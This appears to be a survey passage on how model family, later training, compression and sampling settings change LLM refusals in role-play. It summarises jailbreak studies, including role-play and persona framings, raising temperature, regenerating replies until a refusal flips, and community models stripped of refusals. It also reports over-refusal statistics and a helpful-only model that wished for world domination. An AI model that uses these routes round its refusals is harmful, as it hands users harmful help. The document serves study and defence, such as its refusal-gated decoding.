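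In *Evaluating Roleplay Jailbreak Vulnerability and Defense in Open-Source LLMs*, master's students Gurung, Ghimire and colleagues put each of the 520 AdvBench requests into three role-play framings, such as casting the model as an instructor, a storyteller or a formal institution. They ran all six models locally in 4-bit form and without random sampling, which removes two of the complications in Pal's comparison.

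The larger model gave harmful replies less often in one of the two same-family comparisons and more often in the other. Llama-2-13B gave harmful replies to 4.1% of the role-play prompts and Llama-2-7B to 28.7%. In the Falcon family, the rates were 90.9% at 11B and 86.9% at 7B. The role-play framing had little effect on the Llama models, whose rates without it were 3.8% at 13B and 25.6% at 7B, but it raised Falcon-7B's rate from 36.5% to 86.9%. That increase is less certain because the judge agreed less with human labels on Falcon-7B (kappa 0.49) than on either Llama model (kappa 1.00), based on 50 replies per model.

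Llama-3.2-3B, the smallest of the seven models that Niloy and Rahaman compared, did as well on role-play prompts as any of them. It gave a harmful or partly harmful reply to only one of 50 such prompts. But it gave such replies to 41 of 50 prompts that framed the request as a hypothetical scenario, so its success with role-play doesn't show a general resistance to fictional framing.

A strong enough persona prompt can also make size irrelevant. In tests by Li and colleagues, the persona prompt AIM succeeded every time against four models ranging from 7 to 36 billion parameters.

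The plain rates and the log-odds shift allow a rough guess about ordinary character cards. If a fairly mild card only doubled the odds of harmful compliance, Qwen2.5-0.5B would go from 11.8% to about 21%, a rise of about nine percentage points, and Qwen2.5-72B from 1.8% to about 3.5%, a rise of less than two. The doubling is hypothetical, and a real card might affect the two models differently, particularly if the small one loses track of a long description. But if everyday cards do produce similar shifts at every size, a small model would need firmer refusals to begin with to stay as safe in character as a large one.

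## How model family, later training and community versions shape refusals

A role-player may run a model that has been modified several times since its developer released it. Someone may train the base or chat model further on another model's answers or on people's preferences. Hobbyists then fine-tune the result on fiction, blend it with other models and compress it to fit a home computer. Each step can change what the model refuses, but the final version often still has "Llama" or "Qwen" in its name.

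### Two kinds of mistake

Chat models already differ a great deal when their developers release them. In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) compared 21 open-weight models without a persona, using greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token. One of their test sets, OR-Bench, contains harmless requests that look risky and a smaller number of harmful ones. A Llama model classified each reply as a refusal, a safe answer or an unsafe answer.

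Llama-3-8B refused 11.12% of the harmless requests and gave unsafe answers to 0.30% of the harmful ones. DeepSeek-R1-7B refused only 0.26% of the harmless requests but gave unsafe answers to 29.71% of the harmful ones. Qwen2.5-7B had low rates of both errors, at 0.80% and 0.16%, so it did not show the trade-off that the other two models suggest. Its rate of mistaken refusals was about a fourteenth of Llama's, but their rates of unsafe answers are too close to separate the two models, since each amounts to one or two replies. Airavata, an Indian model, did badly on both measures, refusing 40.70% of the harmless requests and answering 11.70% of the harmful ones unsafely.

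Across the models, the correlation between over-refusal and harmful compliance was −0.032, and Al Hasan and Biswas conclude that the two are effectively independent. That conclusion is too strong, because the result depends heavily on one model, Airavata. Without it, the rates in the paper's appendix give a correlation of roughly −0.4. With so few models, even that correlation could be due to chance, but the data fit a modest trade-off at least as well as they fit no trade-off. The audit does show that a model can avoid both over-refusal and harmful compliance, at least on plain questions.

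Some of the mistaken refusals would be a nuisance in fiction. Llama-2 refused to explain how to "kill" a Python process, which means stopping a program. Llama-3-8B refused to respond to someone who wrote that they were proud to be Jewish. In ToxiGen, a test set about demographic groups, Llama-3.1-8B refused 8.61% of the harmless prompts overall but 16.32% of those about Jewish people. A character card that mentions a character's religion might cause similar refusals.

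The figures for harmful compliance are less reliable than those for over-refusal. When a Qwen model judged the same replies, its over-refusal rates correlated with the Llama judge's at 0.990, but its harmful compliance rates correlated at only 0.356. One researcher checked 50 cases where the judges disagreed and reports agreeing with the Llama judge in 47 and the Qwen judge in 41. Those counts can't both be right if the judges gave different labels in all 50 cases, because they add up to 88.

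*Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) tested the same Llama model as a judge of 300 replies from other models. It agreed with a human on whether the reply complied in only 68.3% of cases. That study used different instructions and labels, so its error rate may not apply to the audit, but small differences between models in the audit are weak evidence. Judge error is much less likely to explain the gap of almost 30 points between DeepSeek-R1-7B and Qwen2.5-7B.

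### Families change between generations

Al Hasan and Biswas also argue that refusal behavior is stable within a family, so one model gives a reasonable idea of how the others behave. Their results only partly support this. The table gives percentages for two families, with DeepSeek-R1-7B for comparison.

| Model | Over-refusal, OR-Bench | Harmful compliance, OR-Bench | Over-refusal, ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|
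| Llama-2-7B | 10.38 | 0.00 | 6.62 |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12 | 0.30 | 17.08 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.67 | 0.46 | 8.61 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.26 | 4.36 | 1.99 |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 0.85 | 4.30 | 3.24 |
| Qwen2-7B | 2.91 | 0.33 | 2.67 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.80 | 0.16 | 3.32 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26 | 29.71 | 0.93 |

Llama's over-refusal on ToxiGen more than doubled from Llama 2 to Llama 3, then halved in Llama 3.1. The paper's discussion compares only Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, so it leaves out the increase in Llama 3. Llama-3.3-70B seems more like a permissive Qwen model than the smaller Llamas, although it was the judge and so labelled its own replies. The difference between the Llama and Qwen families was not statistically significant for either over-refusal (p = 0.07) or harmful compliance (p = 0.14).

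In their 32-model study, Li and colleagues found larger changes between generations. Two Qwen releases from July and September 2025 were significantly safer than Qwen3 and Qwen2.5. Mistral's 14-billion-parameter model from December 2025 had an attack success rate 40.2% lower than that of an older 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. Al Hasan and Biswas tested no Qwen model newer than Qwen2.5, so they couldn't have seen the Qwen improvement.

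The studies also measured different things. Al Hasan and Biswas asked plain questions, on which many models already give almost no unsafe answers and so have little room to improve. Li and colleagues scored each model by its worst result under several attacks, which left much more room. The results under attack are probably the better guide to role-play, since a character card is also a kind of framing.

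Newer models don't always refuse more firmly. In the same study, three models released between July and September 2025 did worse than Llama-3.1-8B, which was over a year old by then.

The study's most useful comparison is between paired Qwen models that share a base model, and so have the same size and pretraining. Qwen trained one of each pair to follow ordinary instructions and the other for long reasoning, and the two differed greatly in safety. That difference must come from the later training. A family name is useful mainly as a rough sign of what that training was like.

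### Open-weight and proprietary models

In an April 2026 comparison, proprietary models violated medical ethics much less often than open-weight ones. In *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, Nakao and Takemoto (2026) had 72 models control a simulated robot in a patient's room. Each model received 270 harmful instructions, such as ignoring an emergency alarm. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 then judged whether each response violated any principle of medical ethics. The median violation rate was 23.7% for the 26 proprietary models and 72.8% for the 46 open-weight ones.

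Release date explains part of this gap. Newer models did better in both groups, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old proprietary model, had a violation rate of 93.3%. But proprietary models did better than open-weight models of about the same age.

Size may explain some of the rest. Among the open-weight models, each standard-deviation increase in the logarithm of model size was associated with a violation rate 10.5 percentage points lower. Proprietary developers don't publish their models' sizes, so nobody can make the same adjustment for them. Proprietary services may also add filters. Nakao and Takemoto turned off extended reasoning wherever they could, which may have helped some models and hurt others.

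The prompts for controlling a hospital robot had a similar structure to prompts for chatting with a pirate. They gave the model a role, described a room with patients and equipment, and demanded replies in a fixed format. In the experiments by Chowdhury and colleagues, this combination of persona, scene and instructions weakened refusals more than any part of it alone, which may be one reason the violation rates were so high.

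Llama models had the highest average violation rate of any family, at 80.7%, even though the smaller ones were among the most cautious in the audit by Al Hasan and Biswas. A family that often refuses plain questions may therefore still comply often in role-play. After adjusting for size and release date, Nakao and Takemoto found almost no difference between open-weight families, but they compared only four.

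The robot study also helps explain why the audit found no trade-off. Each harmful instruction had a harmless counterpart, and across all 72 models the correlation between violations and over-refusals was only −0.099. The correlation was much stronger within Anthropic's Claude family (−0.893) and Google's Gemini family (−0.821), though these are rough estimates because each family had only seven models. The results suggest that making an existing model more cautious does increase mistaken refusals, but that differences in overall quality hide this trade-off when models from many developers are pooled.

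### What distillation leaves out

Distillation trains one model, the student, on another model's answers. If those answers are all step-by-step solutions to mathematics problems, the student's training includes no examples of refusal.

DeepSeek-R1-7B is a student of this kind. It started as a Qwen2.5 math model and then learned from reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1. The large difference between "DeepSeek" and "Qwen" in the audit is therefore between two descendants of Qwen2.5.

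In their study of small models, Wang and colleagues found that this student complied with 51.4% of plain harmful requests, and a smaller one with 1.5 billion parameters complied with 27.1%. Nearly all of the students' written reasoning began by treating the request as a problem to figure out. Wang and colleagues also tested two other students with 1.5 billion parameters, whose training data included reasoning about safety. Their average attack success rates were 6.7% and 1.6%, compared with 28.9% for the ordinary student of that size. The lack of safety examples in the training data seems to matter more than distillation itself. But attack success rates don't measure whether the two safer students also refuse more harmless requests.

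Li and colleagues found mixed effects of distillation on safety, although they describe the loss of safety as systematic. In one test, they added compliant words to the end of harmful AdvBench requests. The attack success rate of a 70-billion-parameter Llama chat model rose from 7.9% to 58.6% after distillation. In a similar test on SORRY-Bench, the rate for Qwen3-8B fell from 16.1% to 9.0% after distillation.

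How much distillation weakens refusals probably depends on the starting model. The Llama model refused firmly before distillation, but some other students started as base models without safety training, so they had no trained refusals to weaken.

### Preference training that rewards helpfulness

Preference training can strengthen refusals when the data includes harmful requests for which a refusal is marked as the better reply. In general-purpose data, both replies usually answer a harmless request, and the better one may be fuller or friendlier. Training on these pairs doesn't reward refusing, and a model that learns to open with eager help may do the same for harmful requests.

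Wang and colleagues compared published models that had only supervised training with versions that were also trained with direct preference optimization. With the added training, MiniCPM-2B complied with 32 of 70 plain harmful requests, up from 13. Its average over all twelve kinds of test rose from 41.7% to 60.5%. The same average rose by about 9 and 7 percentage points in two pairs of H2O-Danube models.

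The effect was not uniform. One of the Danube pairs hardly changed on plain requests, and the other resisted the multi-turn Crescendo attack better after preference training. The comparison also uses finished models and was not a controlled experiment, so developers may have changed other things between versions. However, Olmo 3's unsafe rate rose during preference training, which supports the same conclusion.

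The extra training also led models to often refuse at first and then help anyway, so software that checks only for refusal phrases will overestimate their safety.

### Fine-tuned, merged and compressed copies

The effects of character training, described earlier, depend heavily on the dialogue, and the same seems true of community fine-tuning for other purposes. Nakao and Takemoto compared 14 medical versions of open-weight models with their general-purpose counterparts. The medical versions' violation rate was 3.4 percentage points lower on average, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and only seven of the 14 improved.

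Individual models changed more than the small average suggests, some becoming safer and others less safe. One group of medical models was consistently safer than its Llama counterparts, while several others were less safe. MedGemma, a medical version of Google's Gemma, was safer than its counterpart at 27 billion parameters and less safe at 4 billion. The original model's refusal rate is therefore not enough to predict how often a fine-tuned copy will refuse.

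Copies can also react differently to the same system prompt. Nakao and Takemoto added a reminder to behave responsibly to the prompts of the 17 models with the highest violation rates. The reminder lowered the average violation rate only from 90.1% to 84.6%. In the 4-billion-parameter MedGemma, it raised refusals of harmless instructions from 7.0% to 96.3%, which made the model useless for its task. Wang and colleagues found that a similar reminder worked best in families that already resisted attacks fairly well. A role-player who copies a safety reminder into another character card may get a very different result if the model also changes.

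Merging combines the parameters of two or more models without further training. In the simplest version, each new parameter is a weighted average,

θ = αθ_A + (1 − α)θ_B,

where θ_A and θ_B are the corresponding parameters of the two models and α is the weight given to the first. Behaviour doesn't average in the same way, because the parameters work together across many layers. An equal blend of a model that refuses 90% of harmful requests and one that refuses 10% might refuse far more or far less than 50%. Evidence on what merging does to refusals is scarce. Until someone tests a particular merge, its refusal rate is a guess.

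Quantization stores each parameter with fewer bits. A model with 8 billion parameters takes up about 16 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, but about 4 gigabytes at 4 bits. Four bits can represent only 16 values, so the software scales small groups of parameters to limit the error, then rounds each parameter to the nearest value. The rounding slightly changes the probabilities of the next token, which could change whether the model refuses a borderline request.

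When Wang and colleagues tested three methods of quantization on Qwen2.5 models, attack success fell slightly, by 15.9% with the best method. This is probably a relative change, since they describe a fall from 43.8% to 37.6% elsewhere as a reduction of 14%. The improvement was clearest against attacks that search for effective wording using the model's gradients, and these have little to do with role-play. Attack success may also have fallen because compressed models understand complicated prompts less well. Still, these results don't suggest that ordinary 4-bit or 8-bit compression causes lost refusals.

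### How recommendations select models

Role-players generally want a character who stays in the scene. A justified refusal can interrupt the scene as much as a mistaken one, so people who recommend the models that interrupt least will tend to favour those that make fewer refusals of both kinds.

Suppose a group of players sends each of three models 980 harmless requests and 20 harmful ones. These numbers are invented:

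| Model | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests refused | Total interruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nervous | 49 | 19 | 68 |
| Careful | 5 | 19 | 24 |
| Loose | 5 | 10 | 15 |

The permissive model ranks first when models are ranked by how rarely refusals interrupt the role-play, although the careful model wrongly refuses no more harmless requests. Players who never ask for anything harmful would have equally smooth conversations with both, so their recommendations can't show which model is more likely to refuse harmful requests.

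A model can refuse a request without breaking immersion if the character declines in its own voice, as Kuaishou's game characters were trained to do. A player who notices refusals only when they break the scene might not count such a reply as a refusal.

Hardware narrows the choice further. Sokhansanj surveyed models whose descriptions suggest weakened refusals or role-play and found that the most common size was about 8 billion parameters. More than half came in a file format designed for consumer hardware. Uncompressed versions nevertheless had the most downloads, so people don't always choose the smallest file. (The survey inferred compression from labels, which makes this finding less certain.)

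10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) found that the number of applications using uncensored models tracked how easy the models were to install more closely than how many were available. In Sokhansanj's data, 20 accounts supplied almost 86% of recorded downloads, so a few people's decisions about which models to package can shape what many others run. Both surveys focus on models with weakened refusals, and ordinary role-play models may spread differently.

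This selection also makes it harder to tell what changed a model's refusals. If a recommended role-play model refuses less than the developer's original, its later training may have weakened its refusals. But players may also have tried many role-play models and recommended the ones that happened to refuse least.

### Versions made to refuse less

Some makers of community versions weaken refusals on purpose. 10a Labs counted 3,471 original models of this kind published between January 2024 and March 2026, along with 8,164 compressed copies. Sokhansanj's earlier count of 8,608 is less useful because its search terms included "roleplay", which probably brought in models whose makers never tried to weaken refusals.

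Even these versions don't comply with everything. Sokhansanj gave 50 unsafe prompts to 20 modified models and five originals. On average, the modified models complied fully or partly with 80.0% of the prompts, compared with 19.2% for the originals. The other 20% includes nonsense and software errors as well as refusals, so the modified models refused less than 20% of the time.

*(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning* (2026) examines the side effects of making models "helpful-only", meaning that their makers intend them to comply with every request, for instance so that researchers can test them for dangerous abilities. The study covered two modified Qwen models and helpful-only versions of three Claude models.

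Some of them behaved badly on questions unrelated to refusal. One of the Qwen models suggested crimes to users and wished for world domination. The helpful-only version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 still often refused harmful requests. Some models complied and then expressed regret when the user asked about it, which suggests that the training had changed their replies without giving them a consistent character.

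Two of the side effects could matter a lot in role-play. Most helpful-only models kept helping with harmful requests even when the system prompt told them to refuse, although they could follow other system prompts. Such a model might be unable to play an honest character convincingly, because the character would help with anything. Many were also colder. When users mentioned a breakup or a death and then asked about something else, the original models almost always expressed sympathy, while many of the helpful-only ones just answered the question. A system prompt asking for compassion restored some of the warmth.

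To find the cause, the researchers trained three models to comply and saw many of the same problems. When they replaced the compliance data with the same amount of harmless data, harmful compliance stayed low. In 2023, training on harmless data had clearly weakened Llama 2's refusals, so newer models may withstand such training better, although the data also differed. Teaching the models a coherent helpful-only character reduced most of the problems, including their inability to follow system-prompt instructions to refuse, but they still agreed with users' delusions.

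Another experiment suggests why refusals can be hard to remove completely. Researchers trained open-weight base models to follow instructions using only harmless mathematics conversations. Some of the models then often refused harmful requests, though this training hadn't taught them to. They had presumably learned to refuse from pretraining text, which may contain many examples of AI assistants refusing.

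### The case for fewer refusals and the case against

Supporters of unrestricted models often appeal to freedom and to concerns about concentrated power. In NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), a developer of software for removing refusals objects to a "very small set of entities that decide what is acceptable". He compares AI models to search engines, which people can also use for good or ill, and warns that keeping unrestricted models from the public "will lock in power structures forever". Noam Schwartz, who runs an AI security company, mentions practical uses in cybersecurity research and catching criminals.

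Opponents of open-weight models point out that nobody can supervise how people use them on private computers. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report*, acknowledge that these models benefit research and transparency, but note that people can modify and use them without developer oversight. They report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material.

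Samuel Hunter, who studies terrorism at the University of Nebraska at Omaha, worries more about modified models encouraging people than about the information they provide. He told NPR that some respond to talk of a bomb with bubbly enthusiasm, and asked listeners to "imagine somebody that has no other kind of social connection". His concern applies directly to companion characters, which appeal to people because they are warm and always available. But NPR's evidence about how people use these models is mostly anecdotal, because the models run offline.

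Role-players who only want to avoid mistaken refusals don't need an unrestricted model. The audit by Al Hasan and Biswas suggests that better training can make such refusals rare without increasing harmful answers. But that audit used plain questions, and the Llama results in the robot study suggest that a model that behaves well on plain questions may not do so when playing a role.

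## How sampling settings change the chance of a refusal

Sampling settings control how the software picks each token from the model's probabilities, so role-players can use them to change how often a character refuses without changing the model or the character card. The effect is usually small for a single reply to a plain request, but it grows when people regenerate replies.

### From scores to a choice of token

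For each token i in its vocabulary, the model calculates a score zᵢ, called a logit. The software turns these scores into probabilities with the softmax formula,

P(i) = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T),

where T is the temperature and the sum covers all tokens. At T = 1, the probabilities are the model's own. A lower temperature widens the gaps between scores, so likely tokens become even likelier, and a higher temperature narrows them. As T approaches 0, the top token's probability approaches 1. This limit is greedy decoding.

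A high temperature also gives more weight to thousands of tokens that make no sense in context. Truncation removes improbable tokens before the draw and rescales the rest so that they add up to 1. Top-k keeps the k most probable tokens. Top-p keeps the smallest group of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Min-p keeps every token for which

P(i) ≥ m × P(top),

where m is the chosen setting and P(top) is the probability of the most probable token. With a min-p of 0.1, a token stays if it is at least a tenth as probable as the favourite.

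Suppose a reply can open in only two ways, one that starts a refusal and one that starts an answer. If the refusing opening leads by d logits, its probability is

P(refusal) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d/T)).

| Lead of the refusing opening | T = 0.7 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 logits | over 99.9% | 99.97% | 98.2% |
| 3 logits | 98.6% | 95.3% | 81.8% |
| 1 logit | 80.7% | 73.1% | 62.2% |
| −3 logits (answering leads) | 1.4% | 4.7% | 18.2% |

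In this two-token case, the lead equals the log-odds of a refusal, and sampling at temperature T divides it by T. Raising the temperature therefore barely affects nearly certain refusals but makes less certain ones noticeably rarer. When the model is more likely to answer than refuse, raising the temperature makes refusals more common.

Two programs with identical settings could produce different refusal rates if they apply min-p and temperature in a different order. For example, the refusing opening may lead the answering one by 3 logits, with min-p set to 0.1 and the temperature to 2. If the software applies min-p first, the answering opening is only e⁻³ ≈ 0.05 times as probable as the refusing one, so min-p removes it and the model always refuses. If the software applies the temperature first, the ratio rises to e⁻¹·⁵ ≈ 0.22, so the answering opening stays, with a probability of 18.2%.

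The same thing can happen with top-p. At a top-p of 0.95, the refusing opening reaches the limit on its own if top-p is applied before temperature (when its probability is 95.3%), but not if top-p is applied after (81.8%). Top-k gives the same result in either order, because temperature doesn't change the ranking of tokens.

### Why role-players turn the temperature up

Role-play users are often advised to choose more random sampling settings than the developer's defaults. Howard and colleagues note that greedy and low-temperature decoding can produce bland or repetitive text, and that more randomness helps in creative writing. Repetition is especially noticeable in role-play, where the same character may talk for hours. Players who regenerate a reply also want a different one.

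High temperatures are usable only with suitable truncation. With Llama-3.1-8B's default top-p of 0.9, an automatic detector flagged 70.5% of replies as degenerate at temperature 1.5 and 99.97% at temperature 2. When Howard and colleagues switched that model to p-less sampling, which adapts the cut-off to the model's certainty, its replies stayed coherent.

Developers suggest widely different sampling settings, and Li and colleagues kept each developer's settings in the comparison of 32 models. The ordinary chat version of Qwen3-Next-80B used a temperature of 0.7, a top-p of 0.8 and a top-k of 20. Its reasoning version used a temperature of 0.6, a top-p of 0.95 and the same top-k. Seed-OSS-36B used a temperature of 1.1 and a top-p of 0.95, so temperatures above 1 are not used only for role-play.

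Truncation may matter more than temperature when someone replaces a developer's defaults with a role-play preset. For example, a preset might change the chat version's settings to a temperature of 1.2 and a min-p of 0.05, with truncation applied after temperature. In the two-token case with a lead of 3 logits, the defaults make refusal certain, because the probability of the refusing opening alone exceeds the top-p limit of 0.8. The preset lowers the chance of refusal to 92.4%. If the temperature rose to 1.2 but the old top-p stayed, refusal would still be certain, because the answering opening could only be sampled at a temperature above about 2.2.

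Repetition penalties are another difference to check. They lower the scores of tokens that have already appeared, and Qwen2.5-7B's defaults include a mild one. If the software counts tokens from earlier turns, a strong penalty could make a character less likely to repeat the usual wording of a refusal later in the chat. The character might then refuse in other words or comply.

### How many refusals survive

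Howard and colleagues (July 2026) provide the most detailed recent measurements. They gave seven open-weight models 2,650 prompts from three public test sets. Of these, 1,300 called for a refusal and 1,350 for an answer. Each model first replied with greedy decoding, and a panel of three other models decided by majority vote whether it had refused. The researchers then sampled ten replies to each prompt at temperatures of 1, 1.5 and 2.

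The table covers the prompts that each model refused under greedy decoding. The "refusals kept" columns are averages over the three test sets, weighted equally. The last two columns give the share of refused prompts for which at least one of ten samples was a coherent non-refusal. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Refusals kept, T = 1 | T = 1.5 | T = 2 | Any non-refusal in ten, T = 1 | T = 2 |
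|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95.1 | 92.8 | 91.5 | 17.2 | 25.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 96.4 | 94.7 | 93.3 | 10.9 | 20.6 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 95.9 | 94.4 | 86.7 | 14.2 | 28.4 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 97.6 | 96.3 | 94.6 | 10.5 | 20.3 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 95.2 | 92.0 | 88.3 | 16.9 | 38.2 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 98.4 | 97.4 | 96.5 | 6.8 | 14.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.1 | 97.9 | 92.2 | 3.2 | 15.6 |

On average, 96.8% of refusals under greedy decoding remained refusals at temperature 1, 95.1% at 1.5 and 91.9% at 2. Moving from 1.5 to 2 eliminated nearly twice as many refusals as moving from 1 to 1.5. The largest model, Qwen3.8-27B, kept the fewest refusals at temperature 2, but each model had its own truncation settings, so the models can't be compared cleanly. Llama's p-less sampling and Qwen2.5's strict top-p of 0.8 may have preserved refusals to different degrees.

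Some of the 8.1% of refusals lost at temperature 2 were replaced by incoherent text rather than harmful replies. Incoherent text made up as much as 7% of Qwen3.8-27B's output on one test set. Other refusals were mistaken to begin with. Of the 1,107 prompts Qwen2.5-7B refused under greedy decoding, 88 were harmless, so losing those refusals was an improvement. Howard and colleagues don't report how much real help the remaining non-refusals gave.

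The panel seems to count too many refusals. It agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 45 of 50 replies, and it labelled the other five as refusals when the majority did not. Two of those five declined requests about fictional things, including Sherlock Holmes's medical records.

Counting only the refusals that survive sampling also leaves out those that sampling adds. Gemma-4-E2B refused 83.5% of the harmful prompts in XSTest under greedy decoding and 85.1% at temperature 2, while Llama-3.1-8B's rate on the same prompts fell from 96.0% to 91.3%. The bottom row of the two-token table predicts increases like Gemma's for prompts where answering was the more likely option.

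### Refusing in different words

High temperatures change the wording of refusals much more than their number. Howard and colleagues classified Qwen2.5-7B's replies to the harmful prompts it had refused under greedy decoding. The share of samples that began with a familiar refusal, such as "I'm sorry, but I can't", fell from 72.5% at temperature 1 to 47.3% at temperature 2. Refusals of all kinds fell only from 95.6% to 92.5%, because the model more often objected to the request or steered away from it without the stock phrase. A search for familiar openings would therefore have overstated the drop in refusals, showing 25 percentage points instead of about 3.

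Keyword counts are therefore a poor guide to the effect of temperature, just as they are to the effect of a persona.

The models' activations help explain why so many refusals persist when sampling settings change. A simple classifier used the activations at the last token of the prompt to predict, almost perfectly, whether each model's greedy reply would refuse. A refusal is therefore largely determined before the model produces a word, and it can begin in several different ways.

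A different opening can still change the outcome. When Qwen2.5-7B sampled replies at temperature 2 to prompts it had refused, 43% of samples departed within four tokens from the opening produced by greedy decoding. About half of those matched no known refusal opening. The other half used different refusal wording, and an internal feature linked to refusal was active about half as often as with the usual wording. Where safety training mainly affects the first few words, these departures could lead some replies to answer the prompt.

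### Checking for a refusal before sampling

Howard and colleagues propose a remedy called refusal-gated decoding, which lets greedy decoding decide whether to refuse and uses the chosen temperature for everything else. It works as follows:

1. The software processes the prompt once and stores the result, so it doesn't have to repeat that work.
2. It starts a reply with greedy decoding. After each token, it checks whether the text could still be the start of a refusal, using a list of known refusal openings.
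3. If the text stops matching the list, the software throws it away and samples a new reply from the original prompt at the chosen temperature. Most ordinary replies fail the check within the first three tokens.
4. If the text keeps matching, the software completes the greedy reply and returns the refusal.

The list combines general refusal phrases with others learned from each model's own replies. Because the software discards the trial text, any sampled reply a user gets is exactly what the usual settings would have produced.

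At temperature 2, the method raised the average share of refusals kept from 91.9% to 98.3%. The share of refused prompts that got at least one non-refusal in ten samples fell from 14.5–38.2%, depending on the model, to 1.5–11.9%. The median delay for replies that weren't refusals rose by 2.2–4.3%. Generating a complete greedy reply first would have nearly doubled the waiting time for about the same protection. A variant that also reads the model's activations added at most 0.5%.

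Most of the remaining losses come from refusals that the list misses. It missed 20.3% of Qwen2.5-7B's refusals, usually because they opened with a deflection or an objection. About four in five of those prompts still got a refusal when sampled, so the model lost only 4.3% of its refusals overall. Llama's refusals were more uniform, so the list missed only 2.5% of them, though 40.4% of the missed ones turned into non-refusals.

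These misses could be a serious problem for role-play, because a list of phrases like "I'm sorry" would not match the pirate captain's scornful refusal. The method also does nothing when the persona already gets the model to answer under greedy decoding, because there is no refusal to keep.

Role-players may also dislike the gate because it preserves mistaken refusals as well as justified ones, and regenerating will usually bring the same refusal back. On JailbreakBench, one of the three test sets, Gemma-4-E4B answered 76.6% of the harmless prompts with ordinary sampling at temperature 2, but only 68.5% with the gate. The gate only repeats the model's greedy decision, so better training would have to fix the mistaken refusals.

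### Why studies disagree about temperature

The best-known early result suggested that changing the sampling settings could greatly weaken refusals. In *Catastrophic Jailbreak of Open-source LLMs via Exploiting Generation* (2024), Huang, Gupta and colleagues reported that this method had an attack success rate of 89% on Llama 2 13B, compared with 31% for a method that searches for adversarial text to add to the prompt.

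The two figures count different things, as Chouldechova and colleagues point out. Huang's team sampled eight replies under each of 49 settings, 392 replies per prompt, and then used a scoring model to pick the most harmful. The rival method got a single reply per prompt. Even if each reply had only a 1% chance of being harmful, the chance of at least one in 392 would be

1 − 0.99³⁹² ≈ 98%.

Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the experiment on Llama 2 chat models, sampling 49 replies per prompt under each setting. The attack success rate for single replies stayed near 20% across settings, except at the highest temperatures. The share of prompts with at least one success in 49 replies rose clearly with temperature. The researchers attribute this rise to varied replies combined with many attempts, and conclude that the settings themselves had little effect.

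Raising the temperature can change the success rates of individual prompts a lot while the average stays flat. In an invented example, one of five harmful prompts always succeeds at a low temperature and the other four never do. The average success rate is 20%, and even 49 attempts at each prompt succeed on only one of the five. At a high temperature, the first prompt succeeds 80% of the time and the others 5%. The average is still 20%, but each of the other four now has a 92% chance of at least one success in 49 attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues saw this kind of change, with success becoming less likely on many prompts and rising from practically zero to slightly above it on others.

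Newer studies of prompts designed to defeat refusals also conflict. In *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave two reasoning models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, extra safety training and then varied their sampling settings. On WildJailbreak, attack success rose markedly at temperatures above 0.8, while top-p and top-k had milder effects. *Risk-Adjusted Harm Scoring for Automated Red Teaming for LLMs in Financial Services* (2026) likewise found that attack success rose with temperature in most models, although some were much more sensitive than others.

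In contrast, *Strong but Brittle* (2025) found that the success of its attacks on models that reason about safety changed only marginally between temperatures of 0 and 1.6. One attack became slightly less successful as the temperature rose.

Differences in how close the models were to refusing may explain much of this. Howard and colleagues also used WildJailbreak, but only its plainly worded prompts, most of which the models refused firmly. Chen and colleagues used a harder selection. Their 7B model failed to refuse 18.8% of these prompts even at a temperature of 0.6, so many of its other refusals were probably marginal enough for a higher temperature to reverse. If an attack already succeeds nearly every time, more randomness can remove few refusals and may occasionally restore one.

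Part of the increase that Chen and colleagues saw could also come from how they measured attack success. They counted an attack as successful whenever the model failed to refuse, so incoherent replies at high temperatures may have counted as successes. Howard and colleagues excluded incoherent replies when they counted non-refusals.

Many safety tests use a single temperature, so they don't measure how sampling settings affect refusals. Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024) tested 56 models in *SORRY-Bench*, mostly at a temperature of 0.7, and acknowledged that a fixed setting may not fully capture a model's behaviour. Their results apply to typical assistant use, and the same models may refuse at a different rate in role-play at a temperature of 1.2 with looser truncation.

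### Regenerating until the character agrees

Role-play software usually has a button for generating another reply. If each attempt has the same independent chance p of not being a refusal, the chance of at least one non-refusal in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each independent attempt has a 1% chance of avoiding a refusal, the chance of at least one success is 9.6% in ten attempts and 39.5% in 50. If the chance per attempt is 5%, these rise to 40.1% and 92.3%. A model that refuses 95% of the time may therefore be little obstacle to someone willing to regenerate the response 50 times. Retrying also helps a player whose model has mistakenly refused a harmless scene.

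Chouldechova and colleagues sampled 50 replies from Llama 2 7B at temperature 2 for each of 160 supposedly harmful prompts, without using a jailbreak. For 83% of the prompts, at least one reply was judged successful. An earlier study that sampled one reply per prompt had reported 31% for the same prompts. But some of the prompts were harmless, such as a request for tips on using adult dating apps, so 83% overstates the danger.

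The formula works for a single prompt with a known p. Applying it to a set of prompts with an average p overestimates how many will get at least one non-refusal, because p varies widely between prompts. At temperature 2, 6.2% of Qwen2.5-7B's samples were coherent non-refusals on harmful prompts that it had refused under greedy decoding. If every prompt had that same chance, about 47% of them would have had at least one non-refusal in ten samples. The actual figure was 25.1%, from a set that also included the few harmless prompts it had refused. The non-refusals were concentrated on a minority of prompts, so ten attempts would have produced none for most prompts.

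Attempts are also not independent when the settings or the conversation link them. With greedy decoding, or the same random seed each time, each attempt should produce essentially the same reply. If the player instead keeps a partly compliant reply and continues from there, every later reply depends on it, and the chance of refusal may fall from turn to turn.

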